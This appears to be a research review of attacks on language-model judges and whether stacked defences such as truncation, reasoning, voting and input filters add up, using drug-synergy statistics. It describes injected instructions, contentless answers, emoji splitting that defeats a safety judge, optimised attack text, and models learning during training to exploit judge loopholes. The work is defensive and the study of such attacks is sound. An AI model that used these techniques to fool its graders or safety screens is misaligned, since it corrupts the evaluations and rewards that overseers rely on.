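# Combining defences for language-model judges, and whether their protection adds up

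## How judges are attacked and defended, and what it means for defences to add up

Researchers and companies use large language models to grade the answers of other models. This practice is called LLM-as-a-judge, and the model that does the grading is called a judge. Human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic scores, which count how many words an answer shares with a reference text, miss most of what makes an answer good. On ordinary answers, judges often agree with people more than 80% of the time, according to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

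Judges are also easy to fool, because text that adds nothing to an answer's quality can still raise its grade. People who run judges therefore add defences, often more than one, such as cutting answers short, having the judge reason before its verdict, or taking a vote. Establishing whether two defences together protect better than the stronger one alone is harder than it looks, partly because the usual terms ("add up", "independent", "synergy") each have several meanings.

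### What a judge does

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, sort judging by how many answers the model sees at once. A judge may score a single answer, say from 1 to 5, compare two answers and pick the better one, or rank a longer list. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet fail to prefer the first when it sees the two side by side. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, review experiments in which short attack phrases worked much better on judges that score single answers than on judges that compare two. A comparison creates competing goals for the attacker, and one fixed phrase rarely meets them all.

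Some judges also receive a reference answer. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, the judge gets a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returns yes if the candidate matches the reference and no otherwise. This kind of judge might seem the hardest to fool, since it only has to check for a match.

The verdicts are used mainly in benchmarks, where they decide how models rank, and in training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on questions with checkable answers. A yes from the judge becomes a reward of 1 and a no becomes 0, and training shifts the model toward answers that earn the reward. This process can therefore find a weakness in the judge without any human attacker. Zhao and colleagues came across their main result this way, when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words)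 and only announced that a solution was coming, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding them.

### Kinds of attack

In most of this research, the attacker controls only one answer. Al Masoud and colleagues also describe work on stronger attackers. In one case, poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled the attacker's score. In another, attacks on the judge's own instructions beat attacks inside the answer by 15 percentage points on average. Truncation and voting do little to protect a judge that somebody has already corrupted, so the focus here is on attacks contained in the answer.

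The crudest attack is an injected instruction, which is text in the answer that tells the judge which verdict to give. It can work because a language model receives its task and the material to grade as a single stream of text, with no hard boundary between them. Elaborate wording doesn't seem to be necessary. In one comparison that Al Masoud and colleagues summarise, a plain command worked better on every judge than an attack that overloaded the judge with complicated vocabulary. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, calls injected instructions "instructive" attacks and distinguishes them from "content" attacks, which shift the verdict through the material of the answer without commanding anything.

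One kind of content attack uses contentless answers, which consist only of a punctuation mark, a blank, or a stock phrase that would normally open a worked solution. Zhao and colleagues tested ten such answers on a range of judges, using five sets of reasoning questions and showing the judge the correct answer each time. Averaged over all ten answers and five question sets, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 66.8% of them as correct and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Al Masoud and colleagues attribute the weakness to larger models' tendency to solve the question themselves instead of examining the candidate answer. Banning the known phrases won't help much, because an automatic search of 1.5 million sentences for ones with similar meanings finds new phrases.

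Padding and style attacks keep a real answer but change its length or style. Longer answers tend to score better, which researchers call verbosity bias. It is one of twelve biases that the CALM test framework measures by altering one superficial feature of an answer at a time and recording whether the verdict changes. Al Masoud and colleagues also describe an attack on judges that screen text for safety, in which emojis inserted inside words break up the judge's tokens. One such judge, ShieldLM, flagged 71.9% of a set of unsafe texts before the attack and 3.5% after it.

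The last kind of attack uses optimised text, which an algorithm finds by trial and error against a judge or a stand-in for it. The text may read like an instruction, ordinary prose or noise. JudgeDeceiver, one of the methods in the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues, reached average success rates between 89% and 99% on four openly available judges, where the best hand-written attack peaked at about 40%. Maloyan's own search method, which evolves attacks through mutation and paraphrase, produced the intended verdict 73.8% of the time on a small judge, Gemma-3-4B. Phrases that an algorithm tunes on one model often work on others.

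The kinds overlap, since the first three describe what the text contains and the last describes how the attacker obtained it. But sorting them is useful because a defence tends to work against some attack families (groups of attacks that work in the same way) and not others.

### Where the defences act

Maloyan divides protection into an input layer, a model layer and an output layer. Truncation, chain-of-thought judging and voting fall one into each.

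Truncation cuts the answer to a fixed length, or to a fixed part, before the judge reads it, so any attack text beyond the cut never reaches the judge. Maloyan proves that when a first component turns two inputs into the same output, no deterministic component after it can distinguish them. So if an attacked answer and its clean original are identical after truncation, the judge treats them identically, and later defences add no protection against that attack. Truncation does nothing against a contentless answer, which has hardly any text to cut.

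Cutting an answer short can also do harm. Zhao and colleagues trained judges to reject bad answers, which they made by keeping only the first sentence of 20,000 solutions, because first sentences mostly contain little of substance. A severe enough cut would also reduce an honest answer to its opening, leaving the judge with something close to a contentless attack.

Chain-of-thought judging acts on the judge's computation. The judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so the verdict depends on that text. An explicit check may expose what a quick verdict overlooks, but it could also backfire. If contentless answers succeed because the judge solves the problem itself, more room to reason may lead it to solve the problem more thoroughly and credit the candidate with the result. Whether the defence helps or backfires has to be measured.

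Voting acts on the verdicts. The evaluator runs the same judge several times, with some randomness in its output, and takes the majority verdict. The classic argument for this is the Condorcet jury theorem. As Maloyan states it, if each voter is right with probability above one half and the voters err independently, the majority is right more often than one voter, and approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, voting makes errors more likely. If an attack on a given answer succeeds with probability 30% at each verdict, a majority of five goes wrong about 16% of the time. If the probability is 60%, the majority goes wrong about 68% of the time, so voting helps the attacker.

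The average attack success rate alone doesn't show how voting will affect an attack. If the average is 60% because every answer fools the judge with probability 60%, five votes make the attack more likely to succeed. If it is 60% because 60% of the answers fool the judge every time and the rest never do, five votes change nothing. A committee tries to avoid the second case by taking its votes from several different judge models, on the theory that different models have different weaknesses. Maloyan concedes that even these models can't be fully independent, because they learn from overlapping data.

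The same arithmetic shows how one defence can change the effect of another. In a hypothetical case, chain-of-thought judging lowers the chance of a bad verdict from 60% to 30% on every answer. Voting alone raises attack success by eight percentage points, so anyone who tested only that would reject it. Added to chain-of-thought judging, voting lowers attack success by fourteen points.

### What to measure

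Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the judge gives the verdict the attacker wants. That verdict is a higher score, or a score above a set threshold, if the judge scores answers, and a preference for the attacker's answer if it compares them. False positive rate is the share of wrong or empty answers that the judge accepts as correct. The two measures are equal when a yes-or-no judge is attacked with contentless answers, because every acceptance is both an error and what the attacker wants.

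Neither measures clean accuracy, which is how often the judge is right on ordinary inputs that nobody has tampered with. It has to be reported alongside them, because a judge that rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model tested in its family, had the family's lowest false positive rate on contentless answers. Its agreement with human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.10. The 72-billion-parameter model of the same family reached 0.88 but accepted two thirds of the contentless answers. A defence that made a judge like the larger model behave more like the smaller one would look very successful if only attack success were measured. Defences can also add cost, since five votes cost roughly five times as much as one. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*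 (2025) tested 15 attacks against 8 defences and found that no defence was best on robustness, usefulness and cost together.

Some measured attack success isn't due to the attack. If a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers that haven't been tampered with, part of any measured attack success is ordinary error. Maloyan's bound on a judge's vulnerability includes a separate term for these errors. Defences aimed at attacks can't be expected to remove them, so they set a floor on measured attack success, and two good defences may both reach it. The remedy is to run each defence on the untampered answers too.

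The measured success rate also depends on which attacks are tested. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1 model accepted contentless answers 6.0% of the time on average, but 37.3% of the time for the combination of answer and question set that succeeded most often. An adaptive attack, tuned to the particular defence in use, can push the rate higher still.

### Four yardsticks for a stack

A stack is two or more defences used on the same judge at once. To say whether a stack does better or worse than expected, we first need to define the expected result. Medical statisticians and pharmacologists have argued about how to do this for decades, because doctors combine drugs for the same reasons that evaluators combine defences. Their definitions apply to stacks with little change.

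In an invented example, attacks succeed 60% of the time without any defence (*u*), 30% with defence A alone (*a*) and 40% with defence B alone (*b*). What success rate should we expect with both defences?

| Yardstick | Prediction for the stack | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Best single defence | the smaller of *a* and *b* | 30% |
| Independence prediction | *a* × *b* ÷ *u* | 20% |
| Additive in log-odds | odds of *a* × odds of *b* ÷ odds of *u*, turned back into a rate | 16% |
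| Additive in points | *a* + *b* − *u* | 10% |

The first row is the least demanding, requiring only that the combination beat its strongest member. Foucquier and Guedj (2015) call this the highest single agent in *Analysis of drug combinations*.

Additivity in points means that the percentage-point reductions from each defence are summed. If attacks succeed 60% of the time without defences, and A removes 30 points and B removes 20, both together should remove 50 and leave 10%. This is the natural scale for someone who counts incidents, but it can predict a success rate below zero when the defences are strong. If each defence alone cut attack success from 60% to 20%, the prediction for both would be minus 20%.

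The independence prediction uses the fraction of successful attacks that each defence removes, which is half for A and a third for B. If B removes the same third whether or not A is there, it removes a third of the 30% that A leaves, and 20% remains. Pharmacologists call this Bliss independence, and *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* gives it in its simplest form, as the product of the fractions that each agent leaves unaffected. Here that is one half times two thirds, or one third of the original 60%. A common mistake is to multiply the two success rates directly, 30% by 40%, and get 12%. That calculation counts twice the 40% of attacks that fail against the bare judge, so the prediction is too low and any real stack looks disappointing by comparison.

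The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An attack success rate of 60% has odds of 1.5, which fall to 3/7 with A and 2/3 with B. A therefore multiplies the odds by 2/7 and B by 4/9. Applying both factors to 1.5 gives odds of 4/21, or a success rate of 16%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the scale is called log-odds. It seems more contrived than the other two, but it gives the same answer whether we count the attacks that succeed or the ones the judge resists, and that answer is always between 0% and 100%. Multiplying ratios doesn't guarantee this. The judge resists 40% of attacks undefended, 70% with A and 60% with B, and multiplying those ratios predicts that the stack will resist 105%. Log-odds is also the scale statisticians use by default when they fit models to yes-or-no outcomes.

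At low rates, the choice between log-odds and independence makes little difference. If the rates in the example are divided by ten, to 6%, 3% and 4%, both scales predict a stack rate of about 2%, while points predicts 1%. The scales' predictions differ more for weak judges under heavy attack, which are the cases experimenters most like to study.

Suppose 60 of 100 attacks succeed against the bare judge, and that defence A stops 30 of these and defence B stops 20. If they stop no attacks in common, the stack stops 50 and 10 get through, which is additivity in points. If the defences overlap as they would by chance, both stop the same 10 attacks, and 20 get through. If A already stops all 20 that B stops, 30 get through, the same as with A alone. The yardsticks therefore differ mainly in how much overlap they assume between two defences. *Drug Combinations*, a review of the mathematics, gives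 Bliss's original formula, which accounts for overlap with a term for the correlation between susceptibility to one agent and susceptibility to the other. With zero correlation the formula reduces to the independence prediction, and with full correlation the pair does no better than its stronger member.

Maloyan describes the layers of one multi-layer defence as independent and aimed at different classes of threat. These two descriptions predict different results. If defences catch entirely separate classes of attack, their protection should add in percentage points, but if they are statistically independent, they should catch some of the same attacks by chance. Whether protection adds up also depends on the attacks in the test. Against a mixture of long padded answers and contentless ones, truncation and a second defence might each catch one kind and appear perfectly additive, but against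 contentless answers alone, truncation would appear useless.

### Interaction and improvement

An interaction is the difference, on a stated scale, between a stack's measured effect and the effect expected from its members' separate effects. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give a formula for each scale. With *s* for the measured rate under the stack, the interaction in points is *s* − *a* − *b* + *u*, which is zero when the effects add. For ratios it is *s* × *u* ÷ (*a* × *b*), which is 1 under independence. The odds scale uses the ratio formula with odds in place of rates. Walter and Belo warn that the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another (provided both members have some effect).

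Suppose the experiment gives a stack rate of 16%. Measured in percentage points, the interaction is plus 6, meaning that more attacks succeed than addition predicts, so the defences seem to interfere with each other slightly. Measured as a ratio, it is 0.8, or a fifth fewer successes than independence predicts, so the defences seem to help each other. In log-odds there is no interaction. All three results are correct calculations from the same data, so readers learn very little from a paper that reports "synergy" without naming its scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* adds that an interaction on any scale need not have a meaningful causal interpretation.

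Suppose the result is 25%. That falls short of all three predictions, so a statistician could fairly call the defences antagonistic on every scale. The stack still beats A alone by five points. It is the best of the four options for somebody choosing what to deploy, if that gain is worth the extra resources and any loss of clean accuracy from the second defence.

If 35% of attacks succeed against the stack, however, it does worse than A alone, and adding B has let through attacks that A would have stopped. This is interference in a strong sense, and it remains whichever scale is used. It would be easy to miss without the comparison with A, because 35% is far better than the undefended 60% and better than B's 40%.

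Suppose each defence stops a fixed list of attacks, and the stack stops every attack on either list. The rate in the example can then be anywhere between 10% and 30%, depending on how much the lists overlap. Rates of 16%, 20% and 25% are therefore all compatible with defences that never influence each other. A rate above 30% or below 10% would need another explanation, and a rate below 10% would mean that the pair stops attacks that neither defence stops alone. These limits are somewhat less exact for judges with random output, but a result inside the range is still weak evidence that one defence changes how another works.

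Whether the effects interact and whether the stack beats its best member are thus separate questions, and a yes to one does little to settle the other. Foucquier and Guedj note that when a drug combination beats the highest single agent, this shows the combination has some value but is very limited evidence of synergy. Nor does a shortfall rule out a gain, since the 25% result showed a shortfall on every scale and still a real gain. An operator protecting one judge mostly needs to know about the gain. Interaction matters more to someone predicting how untested stacks will perform, because it determines whether measurements of single defences can be carried over to them.

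The independence prediction is probably the best default for studying interaction in its own right, because it corresponds to a mechanism one can picture and doesn't produce impossible values for attack success. *Combination Cancer Therapy and Reference Models for Assessing Drug Synergy in Glioblastoma* lists as one limitation that it applies only to effects between 0 and 1, but attack success is already a share, so it meets this condition. A more serious objection is the paradox of combining a drug with itself, which Foucquier and Guedj describe. If one preparation is split into two tubes and treated as two drugs, the simple formulas can find synergy where there is only a larger dose. Defences also have doses, such as the truncation length or the number of votes, so a finding of "no interaction" at five votes and one cut-off may not hold at fifteen votes and another cut-off.

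Testing for interaction requires all four rates: no defence, A alone, B alone, and both. An experiment that covers every such combination has a factorial design. Testing whether the stack beats its best member requires only the last three rates. An experiment that only compares an undefended judge with a judge under both defences can show whether the stack helps or harms, but it can't show which defence is responsible or whether either would have done better alone.

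## Chain-of-thought judging with five votes, tested on contentless answers

Reasoning and voting are convenient defences because an evaluator can add them without retraining the judge or altering the answers. Zhao and colleagues tested the two together on their ten contentless answers. In their main experiment, the judge gave a single yes or no. In the follow-up, they used a new prompt to have the judge explain its comparison step by step and then write yes or no on a new line. They ran the judge five times on each input and took the majority verdict. Each input still included the question and the reference answer.

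The comparison of the two set-ups used four openly available judges, a large and a small model from each of two families. Three of the five question sets are mathematical: GSM8K has grade-school word problems, MATH has high-school problems, and AIME has problems close to olympiad level. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning contain general questions, often with answers in words.

Each cell below gives the average false positive rate over the ten answers, first for one direct verdict and then for reasoning with five votes. The last row gives the highest rate for any one answer on any one question set.

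| Question set | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA3-70B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% → 5.3% | 9.0% → 34.6% | 66.2% → 43.4% | 55.0% → 30.8% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% → 34.5% | 15.2% → 23.9% | 76.6% → 66.8% | 83.0% → 48.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% → 95.5% | 12.8% → 87.6% | 83.4% → 96.7% | 79.1% → 77.9% |
| MATH | 78.7% → 81.0% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 85.6% → 42.5% |
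| AIME | 54.0% → 38.1% | 3.9% → 4.2% | 89.1% → 57.4% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
| Average of the five sets | 66.8% → 50.9% | 12.6% → 40.4% | 80.6% → 69.4% | 76.9% → 41.5% |
| Worst case | 90.9% → 97.0% | 31.0% → 91.3% | 95.1% → 97.0% | 92.0% → 79.5% |

Chain-of-thought reasoning with five votes lowered the average rate at which contentless answers fooled three of the judges, but more than tripled it for the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B. That model was by far the hardest of the four to fool when it gave direct verdicts, but it became easier to fool on every question set once it reasoned and voted. On GSM8K, one Japanese opener never fooled its direct verdicts but fooled it on 70.9% of the questions with reasoning and voting.

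The averages also hide differences between question sets. Qwen2.5-72B improved by 16 points overall, mostly because of the two general question sets, but it was already a bad judge of grade-school arithmetic and became slightly worse. The overall figure counts each question set equally, although Multi-subject RLVR has 6,000 questions and AIME has 933. If every question counts equally instead, the same judge improves from about 65% to about 42%.

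Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends heavily on the model and the domain, and that on mathematics the stack tends to raise false positives for the Qwen judges and lower them for the LLaMA judges. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge is an exception on AIME, where its false-positive rate fell by 16 points. Its results there were still mixed, since with the stack it accepted a blank answer much more often (42.0%, up from 17.9%) and a one-word opener much less often (45.7%, down from 90.9%).

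For this judge the average fell while the worst case rose, and it isn't obvious which matters more to an evaluator. If the judge supplies rewards for training, that depends partly on the model being trained. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model against seven judges, after planting 14 patterns of empty or deceptive answer in its fine-tuning data at different rates. The model learned to exploit some pattern in 12 of their 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is how often the model initially produced the pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

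So a high worst-case acceptance rate matters most when the model being trained already tends to write the answer that produces it. Reasoning openers are likely examples, since 94% of the final model's answers were the same opener in the collapsed training run that led Zhao and colleagues to the problem. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that opener on 90.9% of GSM8K questions when judging directly, and on 96.5% with chain-of-thought reasoning and five votes.

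### Why easy questions fared worst

With reasoning and voting, all four judges accepted contentless answers most often on GSM8K, the easiest set, less often on MATH, and least often on AIME, the hardest. With direct verdicts, only Qwen2.5-72B showed this order. Once the judges reasoned and voted, the larger one in each family also accepted more contentless answers than the smaller one on all three mathematical sets.

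Both patterns fit the suspicion that judges solve the problem themselves and credit the candidate with the result. A judge's own solution will nearly always match the reference answer on grade-school problems but mostly won't on olympiad problems, so the judge would wrongly accept fewer contentless answers to the harder problems. A larger judge solves more problems, so it would make this mistake more often.

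LLaMA3-70B's results on GSM8K support the same conclusion. Direct verdicts gave false positive rates between 63.4% and 89.2%, depending on which contentless answer the judge was given. With chain-of-thought reasoning and five votes, all ten rates were between 96.1% and 97.0%, so the verdict barely depended on the answer.

This is still a conjecture. Zhao and colleagues saw Claude 4 ignore its instructions and solve the question first, but they rarely saw other models do so. The question sets also differ in more than difficulty. A fairly easy way to test the conjecture would be to count how often the written reasoning contains a full solution and check whether those are the cases that end in a yes.

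### What five votes can do

Take one input, and let *p* be the probability that the attack succeeds on a single verdict. Five runs of the same judge on the same input are independent draws, so the majority goes the attacker's way with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

The terms cover three, four and five bad verdicts. The factors 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four verdicts are bad.

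Taking the majority of five independent votes changes a 30% chance of a bad verdict to 16.3% and a 70% chance to 83.7%. A 50% chance stays the same. More votes make these changes larger. With fifteen votes, the 30% becomes 5% and the 70% becomes 95%.

Any other defence that moves an input across the 50% line therefore reverses the effect of voting. In the earlier hypothetical case this made votes useful, but it can also make them harmful. Suppose reasoning backfires on an input, as it may have done for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, and raises the chance of a bad verdict from 30% to 70%. Voting alone lowers attack success by 14 points, but added to reasoning it raises attack success by 14 points, to 83.7%. Predictions for the two together, based on their separate effects, are all far too low: 56% from additivity in points, 51% from log-odds and 38% from independence. The defences interact on every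 scale, even though neither mechanically interferes with the other.

The calculation has to be done for each input before averaging, because judges with the same average rate can respond to voting differently:

| How the 40% arises | One verdict | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Every input has a 40% chance | 40% | 31.7% |
| Half the inputs have a 10% chance, half have 70% | 40% | 42.3% |
| 40% of inputs succeed every time, the rest never | 40% | 40% |

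Putting the average into the formula gives 31.7% in all three cases, which is right only in the first. In the last case, the five verdicts are identical on every input, so four of them add nothing. Real judges probably come fairly close to this case. LLaMA3-70B accepted all ten contentless answers at nearly the same rate on GSM8K, which suggests that it accepted them on much the same questions. Different models share weaknesses too, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judges used in training, reports that nine frontier judges together are worth only about two independent votes.

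How often the five votes differ also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. A language model scores every possible next token, divides the scores by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities. At temperature 0 it always picks the top-scoring token. Zhao and colleagues sampled their five verdicts at 0.2, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the fifth power compared with a temperature of 1. A judge that chose yes over no 70% of the time at temperature 1 would choose yes 98.6% of the time at 0.2. Five one-word verdicts at this temperature would almost always agree.

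Written reasoning leaves more room for variation because it has hundreds of tokens, and wherever two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely, the choice between them can change the argument. Publishing how often the five votes split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2 would show how much the verdicts varied.

### Separating reasoning from voting

The prompt, the temperature and the number of verdicts all changed between the two columns of the experiment. Measuring an interaction requires four rates, but Zhao and colleagues measured only two, for the judge with neither defence and the judge with both. Their result therefore can't show whether voting helped or hurt, or whether it interacts with reasoning.

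Under the vote formula, five votes shift the acceptance rate from *p* by at most about 15 percentage points, with the largest fall when *p* is 24% and the largest rise when it is 76%. This limit holds for each input, so it also holds for the average. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K rose by 75 points, so a single reasoned verdict must already have accepted at least 73% of the contentless answers, compared with 12.8% for a direct verdict. The change of temperature could explain part of that gap only if the judge had been close to undecided on very many questions, so nearly all of the damage in this case must have come from the reasoning prompt.

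The same argument shows that reasoning helped elsewhere. Qwen2.5-72B's error rate fell by 46 points on Multi-subject RLVR, and voting can account for at most 15 of them. Of the 20 combinations of judge and question set, 12 changed by more than voting alone could produce. In the other eight, including Qwen2.5-72B's rise from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K, voting could explain all of the change or none of it. Reasoning might even have helped that judge slightly on GSM8K, with voting more than cancelling the benefit.

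Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, because they test a judge with and without it and don't use a vote. They study training in which several computers share their answers and learn from the best ones. An attacker contributes answers that have a correct final result but include an irrelevant phrase or a false equation in the working. A judge, Qwen2.5-14B, reads each answer without a reference and decides whether to admit it. They ran the judge four times with each prompt on each of 100 poisoned answers of each type.

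Without reasoning, the judge admitted 86% of the answers with an inserted phrase, compared with 3.75% with reasoning. For false equations, the rate fell from 19.44% to 1.54%. The judge also became stricter with honest solutions, admitting 74.75% of them, down from 95%. But greater strictness doesn't explain the whole result, because reasoning divided the odds of admission by about 6 for honest solutions, about 15 for false equations and nearly 160 for inserted phrases. The judge had also become better at telling honest solutions from the other two kinds of answer.

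The no-reasoning prompt printed in the paper is written for code and has instructions to look for malicious code or comments, while the reasoning prompt for mathematics has instructions to check every calculation and reject anything irrelevant. If Blagoev and colleagues used the code prompt on their mathematical answers, part of the improvement came from better instructions. The benefit also varied between judges. With the same reasoning prompt, both a smaller and a larger model of the same family still accepted more than a third of the answers with an inserted phrase. The larger model's reasoning often didn't mention the phrase.

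The way the judge generated its text also affected the results. Blagoev and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6, after finding that always taking the most likely token worked very poorly and that allowing too many candidate tokens let attacks through by chance. So temperature matters when interpreting the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

The two experiments needn't conflict. Reasoning lets the judge inspect the sentences and equations in a poisoned solution, but a contentless answer has none to inspect, so the only mathematics the judge can write about is the question.

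### The contrary result from judges without a reference

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence in favour of reasoning and voting in *Generative Verifiers*. They used judges to pick the best of several solutions written by another model. On GSM8K, picking with a reasoning judge that voted 32 times raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Their experiments also partly separate the effects of reasoning and voting. Adding reasoning to a trained judge improved its choices substantially, and adding votes to a reasoning judge improved them further at all three model sizes tested. Two votes were enough to beat a single reasoned verdict.

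Zhao and colleagues present the contrast as one between settings, because their judges saw a reference answer and those of Zhang and colleagues did not. This makes some sense. Without a reference, a judge that solves the problem can compare its solution only with the candidate answer, as it should, but when given a reference it can mistakenly compare its solution with that instead.

The missing reference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because reasoning and votes helped little in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), which studies models that learn to write persuasive wrong answers for judges without a reference. The errors persisted despite stronger judges, prompts that told the judge to recompute the result, and voting among several judges. Forcing the judge to commit to its own answer first cut the false positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. Encouraging a judge to work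 through the problem is evidently weaker than making it write down an answer that it must then compare with the candidate's.

Several other differences seem at least as important as the reference. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their judges on worked examples of checking, keeping only those that reached the right verdict. The judges in Zhao and colleagues' reasoning test had no such training. Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.0 Pro without fine-tuning, using reasoning and 32 votes, and it did worse than their fine-tuned Gemma judges even though it was the more capable model.

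Zhang and colleagues also used a different kind of vote, which they call majority voting but which averages the judge's probability of saying yes over the 32 runs. If that probability is around 60% in each run, the average stays around 60%, whereas a majority of five yes-or-no verdicts would be yes about 68% of the time. Averaging reduces noise without amplifying the judge's leaning, so its effect doesn't reverse at 50%.

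The measure also differs, because choosing the best of several solutions needs only a good ranking. If reasoning raised the judge's score for every solution equally, right or wrong, the ranking wouldn't change and the defence would look harmless. But the same shift would make a yes-or-no judge accept many more wrong answers. Finally, the wrong solutions in the test were mistakes a model made while trying to solve the problem, such as overlooking the word "each" in a question about prices, rather than answers designed to fool the judge.

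The reference is therefore one of at least five differences, and no experiment varies it alone. The simplest test would give one untrained judge the same set of contentless answers with and without the reference, and with and without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' result is good evidence that reasoning and averaged votes help a trained judge rank honest attempts, but it provides little evidence about attack success.

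### Taking the question away

If reasoning fails because the judge solves the problem, removing the problem should help. Zhao and colleagues tested this separately, with direct verdicts. They deleted the question from the prompt, leaving the reference and the candidate answer, and changed no other settings, so the effect can be attributed to the deletion.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B |
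|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% → 4.9% | 9.0% → 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% → 50.1% | 15.2% → 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% → 0.0% | 12.8% → 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% → 2.8% | 22.1% → 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 0.0% |

With the shorter prompt, the average false positive rate over the five sets fell to about 12% for the larger judge and 2% for the smaller one. Reasoning with five votes did far worse, at 50.9% and 40.4%, despite needing at least five times as much computation. It did clearly better only on NaturalReasoning with the larger judge, where its rate was 34.5%, compared with 50.1% for the shorter prompt.

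That exception shows the limit of leaving the question out. For a mathematical problem, the reference is usually a number or a formula, and a judge can check whether the candidate contains it. Answers to open questions may make the same point in different words, and the judge often needs the question to tell whether they agree. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out for mathematics and warn against doing so freely elsewhere. They give only false positive rates for the shortened prompt, so its effect on clean accuracy is unknown. Their main remedy was to retrain a judge to reject empty openings.

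Lyu and colleagues measured how often newer judges accepted contentless answers to 471 mathematical problems, using a prompt that also leaves out the question. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model they ran with its built-in reasoning switched off, accepted a single meaningless symbol as the correct answer on 84.7% of the problems but a reasoning opener on only 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted the opener on 1.5%, a one-word claim of correctness on 0.4%, and none of the other twelve patterns. Progress on one kind of contentless answer evidently doesn't guarantee progress on another, even within one family of models.

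Lyu and colleagues' result for an older judge counts more strongly against the idea that removing the question is enough. Without the question, Qwen2.5-7B accepted the symbol on 69% of the problems and the opener on 86%. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the same model, also without the question, accepted each contentless answer on at most 22.2% of any question set. The problems differed, as did the prompt wording and the form of the verdict (Lyu and colleagues' prompt asks for a 1 or a 0). Such details seem able to undo most of the protection. The near-zero rates on mathematics therefore hold for one prompt, and an evaluator using a different prompt would have to measure the rates again.

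None of these experiments combines the question-free prompt with reasoning and votes. If the suspected mechanism is right, the prompt should interact strongly with the other two. Without the question, the judge has nothing to solve, so its reasoning can only compare the two answers. Reasoning that did harm on GSM8K might then become harmless or useful, and voting would suppress errors instead of amplifying them.

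GSM8K would be a poor test of any further gain with the larger judge, whose rate was already zero without the question, but it could show whether reasoning still does harm. NaturalReasoning leaves more room for improvement. Removing the question lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate there from 62.3% to 50.1%, while reasoning and votes lowered it to 34.5%. Combining the two changes should give a rate of about 28% if they act independently, or about 22% if their effects add in points. A result above 34.5% would mean that removing the question had made the reasoning judge worse, perhaps because it is harder to recognise that two differently worded answers agree without seeing the question.

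## Three input filters and a committee against injected instructions

Evaluators can filter answers for injected instructions before the judge reads them, because such instructions don't belong in an answer. Contentless answers give a filter almost nothing to detect. Evaluators can also run several filters at once. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured three filters separately and together, so the combination can be compared with each filter alone, which the experiment with reasoning and five votes didn't allow.

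They attacked five judges (Gemma-3-27B, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) on four tasks, including reviewing code and predicting which answer people prefer. They used 50 prompts for each combination of judge, task and attack. An attack succeeded if it moved the judge's score by at least two points or reversed a comparison.

The simplest attack was a plain command. Word flooding put a run of rare words before the command, and misdirection surrounded it with text that imitated the evaluation's context. The fourth attack was the evolutionary search mentioned earlier. Each attack succeeded between 41% and 59% of the time on average across the five undefended judges.

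### What the filters caught

The perplexity check measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 100 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Maloyan and Namiot used GPT-2, a small, old model, and flagged texts with a perplexity below 5 or above 100. They also flagged texts whose perplexity varied sharply between 50-token windows, since a jump may mark where an answer stops and an attack begins.

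The instruction filter searches for phrases typical of injected commands. The classifier is RoBERTa-base, a small language model that Maloyan and Namiot fine-tuned on 10,000 adversarial and harmless prompts.

The table gives each filter's evasion rate, the share of attacks it failed to flag. Without a filter every attack gets through, so the independence prediction is the product of the three separate rates.

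| Attack | Perplexity check | Instruction filter | Classifier | All combined | Independence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 45.3% | 32.1% | 39.8% | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Word flooding | 38.2% | 42.5% | 45.6% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misdirection | 52.7% | 58.3% | 61.2% | 35.6% | 18.8% |
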